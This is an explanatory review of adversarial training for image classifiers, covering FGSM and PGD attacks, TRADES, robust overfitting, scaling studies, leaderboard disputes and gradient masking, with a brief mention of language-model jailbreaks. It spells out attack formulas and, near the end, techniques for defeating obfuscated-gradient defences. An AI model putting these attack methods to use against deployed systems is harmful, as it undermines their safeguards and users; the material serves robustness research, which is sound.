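# Adversarial training as a defence against perturbations, and its limits out of distribution

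## What are adversarial perturbations, and what is adversarial training?

An adversarial perturbation is a change, usually a small one, to the input of a machine learning model, chosen to make the model fail. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An image classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers changed the photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see, the classifier labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

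Adversarial training is the defence that researchers have tested most. The developer runs an attack against the model during training and trains the model on the altered inputs, paired with their correct labels. The trained model usually withstands similar attacks far better than an ordinary model does. It is less clear whether it also withstands other kinds of change, other methods of attack, or attacks on images unlike the training images. Doubts about this have led some researchers to defences that act on a model's internal activations as well as, or instead of, its inputs.

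### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the list has 3,072 entries. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. The function also contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Training means finding parameter values that make the labels correct.

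Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss and written L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the parameters, x for the image and y for the correct label. Most classifiers compute a probability for every class, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training then computes the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

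An attacker can use the same calculus, but hold the parameters fixed and adjust the 3,072 input values instead. The gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry per colour value, and a positive entry means that increasing that value slightly would raise the loss. The software that trains a network can also calculate this gradient with little computation. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), describes training as minimising the loss over θ and an attack as maximising it over a change δ to the image.

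A neural network computes in layers. The first layer turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and the last produces the class scores. Each intermediate list is a representation of the input. Small differences between two images can grow as they pass through the layers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues calculated upper bounds on this growth for each layer of AlexNet, a famous image network of the time. The bounds ranged from a factor of 2.75 to a factor of 11. Over eight layers, bounds this large would allow a small difference to become a very large one, though they don't prove that this happens.

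### The perturbation set and the attack algorithm

The perturbation set is the collection of changes that an attacker is allowed to make. Researchers mostly define it by a norm, a measure of the size of the change δ, and a limit ε:

- ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, the biggest change to any single input value.
- ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line length of the change.

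A common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value at once by up to eight steps. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes. With ε = 0.5, an attacker could change only one colour value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values in a 32×32 colour image by about 2.3/255 each.

The sets of allowed perturbations are conventions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains the usual reasoning that a change this small should not alter what the picture shows, and so should not alter its label. This reasoning fails for malware, because an attacker can rewrite a program as heavily as necessary as long as it still does its damage. The paper calls norm limits "highly limited" as a model of real threats, but defends them because a model that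 fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. A model that withstands small changes may still fail against a realistic attacker.

An attack algorithm searches the perturbation set, which defines the permitted changes, for a change that causes failure. If each of 3,072 colour values can move by any whole number of steps from −8 to 8, the set has 17³⁰⁷² members, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can try them all, so the worst case is, as Carlini and colleagues put it, computable in principle but usually intractable in practice, and every practical attack on a large network approximates it.

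A failed attack can therefore mean either that the set contains no harmful change or that the search missed one. Some defences cause the search to miss harmful changes, often by accident, by making the model's gradients useless to an attacker. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but the harmful changes are all still in the set, and an attacker who knows about the defence can often find them by querying the model or using a different loss. This is why Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence under test, and regard tests with off-the-shelf attacks as nearly worthless.

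The same separation matters for language models. There, the change is often a rewording, and the failure is often a jailbreak, in which a prompt gets a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists an attacker's constraints separately from what the attacker knows about the model and how much computation the attacker can use.

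### Two gradient-based attacks

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the slope of the loss at the original image, then moves every input value by the full permitted amount, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. This takes only one gradient computation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

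FGSM relies on slopes measured at one point. Where the loss surface bends, a long step in the initially promising direction can end somewhere harmless. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes shorter steps and measures the slope again after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted region whenever a step has left it. For an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips any value more than ε away from its original to exactly ε away. The attack increases the loss but is called "descent" because it descends on the loss with its sign reversed. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and a limit of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale, starting from a random point inside the permitted region.

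FGSM and PGD can search the same set of allowed perturbations, so swapping one for the other changes only how well the attacker searches that set.

### Why tiny changes add up

A classifier simple enough to calculate by hand shows how changes of only eight steps in 255 can matter. Suppose it answers "cat" whenever a weighted sum of its 3,072 inputs, w·x + b, is positive. Suppose also that the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average absolute value of 0.01, and that each input can change by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314.

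Moving one input by the full amount changes the score by 0.0314 × 0.01, roughly 0.0003, which is nothing. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one. All 3,072 contributions then push the same way:

0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

No permitted change does more. In general the maximum is ε‖w‖₁, the limit times the sum of the absolute weights.

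If the signs are instead chosen at random, about half the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The imbalance is typically about √3,072 ≈ 55 contributions, which moves the score by about 0.017 if the weights are roughly equal in size, and somewhat more if they are uneven. The random and aligned changes have the same size under either norm. Yet if the image started with a score of 0.5, aligned changes of a little over 4/255 would flip the answer, while the random change at 8/255 would fall short by a factor of nearly thirty.

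The gap widens with the number of inputs, n, because aligned contributions grow in proportion to n and random ones only in proportion to √n. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a general version. For a linear classifier, noise in a random direction must be on the order of √n times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label. Roughly the same holds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve gently enough. Even partial control helps an attacker considerably. An attacker who can search only a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions needs a change about ten times the minimum, which may still be invisible.

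Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave almost linearly. This claim is more doubtful, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many distinct linear pieces of the network, more than a path in a random direction does. The arithmetic above shows how small changes can accumulate, but it doesn't fully explain why real networks fail.

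### From a curiosity to a training method

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could defeat linear filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack several widely used kinds of classifier, including neural networks, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013).

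In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues found the phenomenon in deep image networks and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 length, that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. On MNIST, distortions with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%. Perturbations made for one network also caused errors in another trained on entirely separate digits. When they were enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size.

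They also trained on adversarial examples, mostly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits, and got a modest gain, but their search for such examples was too slow to do much more. FGSM was much faster, so Goodfellow and colleagues could train a network on an even mixture of clean digits and FGSM-altered ones. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size achieved almost nothing, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, because the effects of random noise tend to cancel, as in the linear example, and it seldom changes a digit in a direction that causes errors. However, the 17.9% figure only measures resistance to the same one-step attack that supplied the training data.

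Szegedy and colleagues found that altering representations in the higher layers was more useful for training than altering inputs. But Goodfellow and colleagues usually got better results by altering inputs, because a network with unbounded activations could learn to make them so large that a perturbation added to them had little effect.

Modern adversarial training runs an attack algorithm, typically PGD, on each batch of correctly labelled images. The attack searches the perturbation set for a change to each image that raises the current model's loss. The model's parameters, θ, are then updated to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack has to run afresh for every batch because each update changes the model, and earlier perturbations may no longer work. Formally, this procedure approximates the min-max problem of choosing θ to minimise the largest loss that any permitted change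 can cause, but the model trains only on the changes the attack finds.

### Measuring robustness, and two ways for conditions to change

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation set. If a model still classifies 60 out of 100 images correctly under PGD, its robust accuracy under PGD is 60%. The true figure, the share that no permitted change can make the model misclassify, is at most 60%, because a better search might find changes that PGD missed. Overestimates have been common, so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2020), built a public leaderboard of more than 120 models around AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that had lowered almost all of the published robustness figures in an earlier large-scale comparison.

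The same caution applies to newer systems. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports a test of PGD against LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the model's accuracy on 500 questions fell from 87.4% to 79.0%. This seemingly mild drop is the result of only one attack with one configuration, and the paper also describes earlier work in which changes of 1/255 were enough to dictate the captions that a different open model produced.

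"Out of distribution" means differing systematically from what the model met in training. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates two ways this can happen in adversarial training. A threat shift is a difference between the perturbations used in training and those met later, such as a larger ε, a different norm, or another kind of change, like recolouring the image or bending its shapes. A stronger search through the same set of perturbations is not a threat shift. A dataset shift is a difference in the inputs that no attacker caused, such as fog, blur, an unusual viewpoint or, in an example from *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), sketches in place of photographs. A dataset shift can reduce both clean accuracy and resistance to attack. For example, a model may misclassify foggy images that nobody has perturbed, and it may also fail when an attacker perturbs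 foggy images it would otherwise classify correctly.

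## How well does adversarial training protect against gradient-based attacks?

Adversarial training gives substantial but incomplete protection when the attacker stays within the perturbation set used in training and the images resemble the training images. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a strong attack reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about zero. The best adversarially trained classifiers remain about 74% accurate, up from about 45% in 2017. However, they make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers do and take far more computation to train.

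### The objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues wrote the min-max problem behind adversarial training as a single formula:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the perturbation set and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss for one image, and training adjusts θ to minimise the average of this loss. Ordinary training minimises the same average with δ fixed at zero.

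A good solution would come with a guarantee. If the inner maximum is small for some image, then no permitted change to that image can raise the loss much, whichever attack algorithm produces the change. In practice, PGD only estimates that maximum. With a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, one training step on CIFAR-10 goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels, and shift each image to a random point inside the permitted region. A red value of 100, for example, can start anywhere from 92 to 108.
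2. Hold the parameters fixed and run seven PGD steps of size 2 on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss, discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

During adversarial training, projected gradient descent (PGD) runs from only one random start per image on each pass through the data. Training makes many passes, so each image gets many different starts.

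### Why the gradient at the attacked image is useful

The third step treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Once the parameters change, a different perturbation may be the worst, so it isn't obvious that lowering the loss at the old one helps.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that adversarial training helps under certain conditions. When the perturbation δ maximises the loss, shifting it slightly either makes almost no difference to the loss or is prevented by the limit on δ. So for a very small update to the model's parameters, the worst-case loss changes by the same amount as the loss at the current worst perturbation.

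The linear "cat" classifier described earlier shows this exactly. On a picture of a cat, the attacker can lower the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case score is:

w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁

For a positive weight wᵢ, the slope of the worst-case score is xᵢ − ε. The ordinary score has the same slope on the attacked picture, because its slope with respect to a weight is the input value that weight multiplies, and the attack changes that value to xᵢ − ε. Ordinary training on the attacked picture therefore follows the slope of the worst-case score. The −ε term also pulls the weight towards zero, as does the corresponding +ε term for a negative weight. Weights that contribute little to correct answers shrink, and so does ‖w‖₁, which determines how much damage the attacker can do.

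Deep networks violate the theorem's conditions in two ways. First, their loss has kinks where the slope is undefined, which Mądry and colleagues thought harmless because training almost never lands exactly on one. Second, and more seriously, PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest point in the perturbation set. The researchers argued that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it. An update at that point lowers the worst-case loss for an attacker confined to that region, but it guarantees nothing about the rest of the set.

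The evidence that PGD is good enough for adversarial training is experimental. Run from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images, PGD found perturbations that were far apart and nearly perpendicular to one another, yet their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. If the local maxima of the loss are all about equally high, it matters less which one PGD finds. The loss on attacked images also fell steadily during training.

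### The 2017 results and the role of network size

On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% under the strongest attack, which ran 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starts.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. The adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, while a network of the same design with ordinary training scored 95.2% and 3.5%. The 45.8% figure has held up well by the standards of the field, as RobustBench lists a model from the paper at 44.04% under the stronger AutoAttack.

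Network size mattered in both experiments. A narrower CIFAR-10 network, with layers a tenth as wide, reached 79.4% on unaltered images and 43.7% under PGD, so the extra width added nearly eight points of clean accuracy but only two points of robust accuracy. Very small MNIST networks gave the same answer for every digit after PGD training, although they could learn to classify digits when trained without attacks. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary, because it has to put the whole box of permitted changes around each training image on the correct side, not just the image itself.

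The MNIST result also partly depends on the dataset. The trained network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer acted as a set of thresholds that ignore any pixel below a cutoff. MNIST digits are close to pure black and white, so a threshold can remove much of a perturbation without losing the digit. This does not work for colour photographs. Even on MNIST, thresholds alone were not enough. When the researchers built them in by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the network on every test image.

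### A different loss, earlier stopping and more data

The min-max objective trains only on attacked images. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES, a loss that separates being correct from being stable:

L(θ, x, y) + β · max_(δ∈S) D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network computes for x, and D measures how far apart two such lists are. The first term penalises wrong answers on the unaltered image. The second penalises any change in the prediction under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. β sets the balance between them. On RobustBench, the TRADES model has 53.08% robust accuracy and 84.92% clean accuracy, compared with 44.04% and 87.14% for the model from Mądry and colleagues. The two models have the same architecture, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from other differences in training.

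Raising β should make a model more robust and less accurate on clean images, but the gain in robustness continues only up to a point. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied β from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% as β increased. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.69%, so values above 3 reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

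Training for longer can also reduce robustness to attacks on test images. Rice and colleagues drew attention to this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, even as the network keeps improving against attacks on its training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained against ten-step PGD. Robust test accuracy jumped after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the researchers first reduced the size of the parameter updates, and then dropped over the following epochs. The usual remedy is to set aside some training images, test the network on them under PGD after each epoch, and keep the best version. Wu and colleagues describe a widely used 2023 recipe that reserved 1,024 images for this.

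Adding training data helps more. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now add millions of artificial ones made by diffusion models, which learn to generate new images resembling a given collection. A vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on the real images alone reached 56.85% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. When they trained it on nine generated images for every real one, drawing from a pool of 50 million generated images, that figure rose to 73.77%, and clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well.

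Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so this gain probably overstates what other networks would get. Convolutional networks also benefit. RobustBench lists two models of the same WideResNet design from one 2020 paper. The model trained only on CIFAR-10 has 57.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the model trained with additional outside images has 65.88%. The quality of generated images seems to matter as well as their number. A smaller WideResNet scored 63.44% with 100 million generated images in 2021, and another of the same design scored 67.31% with 20 million images from a better generator in 2023.

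### How far would more scale go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved only because nobody has trained a large enough model on enough data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came in seven grades of quality. Every run used the TRADES loss and ten-step PGD, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

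They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack from the number of parameters N, the number of images D and the quality of the images. For generated images as good as real ones, one of these formulas becomes:

loss ≈ 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Adding parameters or images does not reduce the 0.48.

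A second fit, accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, converts these losses into robust accuracy. With 300 million parameters and 100 million images, the predicted loss is 0.062 + 0.143 + 0.48 = 0.685, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%. With infinitely many parameters and images, the loss is 0.48 and the accuracy is about 90%, which is the plateau the paper predicts.

The fits indicated that the previous leading model was too large for the amount of data it had seen. With about the same training compute, a model with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier model with 267 million. The largest run, which used 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, many of them repeats, reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy.

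That run took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time. This is several hundred million times the computation used for their best model. Extrapolating that far is fragile, especially from one family of networks and one training method, and the better algorithms and architectures that Bartoldson and colleagues also argue for could change the curve. Still, the estimate gives strong reason to think that scaling up the 2024 method won't solve the problem on its own.

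#### People also mislabel some attacked images

The human figure comes from a small study in the same paper. AutoAttack had fooled the best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images, then the unaltered versions. On average, they labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is the basis for the finding that people mislabel about 10% of attacked images, which is close to the predicted plateau.

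The researchers argue that some attacked images no longer show what their labels say. They judged 727 of the 2,629 images "invalid" because too few of the labellers (people and GPT-4) could recognise the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid cases, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. An attack could, for instance, make a blurry horse look like something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

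I would not read much into the close match between 90.46% and the plateau.

Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. They scored only about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions, missing more than a tenth of them, so the attack can't explain all of their errors. The better-supported finding is that changes of 8/255 can alter what a small picture shows, contrary to the usual justification for that limit. The problem is worst for robust networks, since earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on them fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks.

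### Which model leads now?

Two papers from mid-2026 rank different CIFAR-10 models first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) chooses a model from *MeanSparse* (2024), with 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) chooses the model from Bartoldson and colleagues.

Both rankings come from RobustBench, which publishes two robustness figures for each model: its accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. The MeanSparse model leads on the first figure with 75.28%, but RobustBench orders its list by the second. A stronger attack cut the MeanSparse model's accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it second to the model from Bartoldson and colleagues, at 73.71%.

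The MeanSparse model is the Bartoldson model with an extra operation in its layers, which replaces internal values close to their average with the average to remove small variations that an attacker might exploit. This also flattens the gradient there, giving a gradient-based attack less information. The stronger attack avoids this problem by using a smooth approximation of the operation when it calculates gradients. *MeanSparse* had included an adaptive attack on a smaller network, and most of the benefit appeared to survive. On the large model, the stronger attack eliminated the benefit entirely. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where RobustBench shows the MeanSparse model falling from 44.78% to 42.25%, and from first place to second.

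Two reported results are higher. In 2025 Wu and colleagues reported that a large vision transformer had 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. RobustBench had not listed the model by April 2026. It has no added component that flattens gradients, so there is less reason to suspect that AutoAttack overestimates its robustness. Wang reported 76.4% for a version of the Bartoldson model with a different final layer, but used a quarter of the test images and 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100. The unmodified model scored 74.1% in the same lighter test. The best figure is therefore about 74% or 75%, and an attacker who can see the model's parameters still succeeds on roughly one image in four.

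### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, covering the two CIFAR datasets and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to ordinary model of matching architecture |
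|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column better estimates the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training itself, since the best ordinary models often have superior architectures. It is still approximate, because 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel matched by architecture were matched only to a related design. With exact matches alone, the gap is −7.92 points for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit and −13.96 for CIFAR-100, while the ImageNet figure doesn't change. In a controlled comparison by Mądry and colleagues, a wide CIFAR-10 network similarly lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy when they switched from ordinary to adversarial training.

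The gap between recent adversarially trained models and the ordinary models matched with them may understate how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Many of the adversarially trained models had millions of extra training images, and the ordinary models generally did not.

On CIFAR-10, robust models now lose less clean accuracy than they used to. The ten most robust models average 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model's 99.50%, which means they make more than twelve times as many errors on unattacked images. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding gap is 21.21 points.

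### The cost in computing

Most of the extra computing in adversarial training goes into running the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the work in forward passes, each of which runs an image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, one to compute the answer and two to compute the gradient for the parameters.

Each PGD step takes about as much compute as two forward passes, less than an ordinary training step, because it needs a gradient only for the image. Ten steps take 20, and TRADES needs one more pass to get the prediction on the unaltered image. The parameter update then takes about six, since the TRADES loss involves both versions of the image. The total is about 27 forward passes, or nine times the compute of an ordinary training step. By the same count, the seven-step recipe from 2017 takes about 17, a little under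 six times the compute of an ordinary step.

This multiplier applies to every training step, and robust models also need more steps. The largest run by Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million samples, the equivalent of 10,000 passes through the original CIFAR-10 training set.

Most of the computing used to train a language model goes into pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, so adversarial training may add proportionally less as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computing adversarial training needs to bring an attack's success rate below 10% on text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open language models. In a case study on spam, the required amount grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.55 to 0.66. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computing for adversarial training, but ten times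 as much for pretraining. This result depended on training against a strong attack. After training against a weaker one that inserts random tokens (words or pieces of words), no model of any size reached the target.

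## What does adversarial training assume about the attack algorithm?

Adversarial training assumes that the attack run during training finds nearly the worst change in the perturbation set for each image, and that no later attack searches the same set much better. Both assumptions have held up fairly well for PGD training on CIFAR-10, where the much stronger AutoAttack found few failures that the designers' own PGD test had missed. They have failed for faster one-step training, for some runs of TRADES, and in the board game Go.

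### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee behind the min-max objective depends on the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set. If that loss is below about 0.69, the correct class always gets a probability above one half, so no permitted change can make the network misclassify the image.

Training uses the loss at the perturbation the attack found, written δ̂ here, which may be lower than the maximum:

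L(θ, x + δ̂, y) ≤ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y)

An image might have a loss of 0.2 at δ̂, where the network gives the correct class a probability of 82%. Another permitted change, which the attack missed, might have a loss of 3 and a probability of 5%. Lowering the left side of the inequality need not lower the right side. The training loss can fall because a parameter update makes the network more robust on that image, or because the update reshapes the loss surface so that the attack no longer finds the high-loss points.

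*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that finding the best attack is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

### The conjecture about PGD

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close enough. Their main evidence was the experiment in which 100,000 random starts led PGD to many different perturbations with similar losses. They conjectured from this that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that an attacker who relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much better perturbations than PGD does. A network trained to withstand PGD would then withstand all such attackers. They compared this to modern cryptography, where systems are designed to be secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

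The conjecture is unproven, and the researchers said that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. If PGD reached such a point from only one start in 100,000, an experiment with 100,000 random starts would still miss it about 37% of the time. A different search method might reach the same point easily.

Results on the CIFAR-10 network fit the conjecture. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training, 45.8% under 20 steps, and 46.8% under 30 steps with a different loss function. The stronger attacks found more failures than the training attack did, but the gains soon became small.

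### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM instead of PGD would save most of the extra computation, because FGSM needs only one gradient per image. But it requires a stronger assumption about the network, because FGSM finds the exact maximum only if the gradient is the same throughout the perturbation set, as it is for the linear "cat" classifier.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a perturbation limit of 8/255. For more than 20 epochs FGSM was an adequate attack, since PGD's average loss was never more than 5% higher. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone testing the network with FGSM alone would have thought it had become twice as robust. Wong and colleagues had named this collapse "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast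 is better than free* (2020).

The network had stopped being approximately linear near the images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the permitted limit. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image had become almost useless for predicting the gradient elsewhere within the limit.

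The same collapse occurred in a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where it could be traced to a single filter. That filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small, noisy changes. Setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the collapse could not be traced to individual filters.

Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point in the perturbation set, and suggested that this helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found evidence against that explanation. They trained a network with PGD but moved every perturbation to a corner of the permitted box, where each colour value changes by the full 8/255, as it does under FGSM. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the extra variety made no measurable difference.

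Their own explanation is that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Reducing the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255, with no random start, worked about as well, giving 45.35% robust accuracy compared with 45.60%. In both cases they stopped training before any collapse.

A random start only postpones the problem. In these experiments, it raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger limits.

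Better remedies check or preserve the accuracy of the one-step attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty for gradients that point in different directions, which prevented the collapse even at 16/255 but made training about three times slower than FGSM alone. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began, and the network recovered each time. The problem also depends on the data and the perturbation limit, since FGSM training on ImageNet did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

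### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the perturbations that fool it. This happens unintentionally when a network collapses under FGSM training. Other defences mask gradients deliberately, and their inventors have often mistaken the failure of gradient-based attacks for robustness.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence can disrupt gradients, and a way around each:

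- Some defences use operations with no useful slope, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real operation when computing the model's answer, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- Some defences are random, so a gradient from one run is unreliable. The attacker averages gradients over many runs.
- Some defences process the image through a very long chain of computations, in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the chain.

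They tested these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a formal proof. Seven relied on disrupted gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partially.

The other two defences both used adversarial training, and the researchers could not lower either one's accuracy below the published figure. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. The other method trained partly on attacks made against an earlier network. It kept about 15% accuracy at half that limit, where PGD training kept more than 70%.

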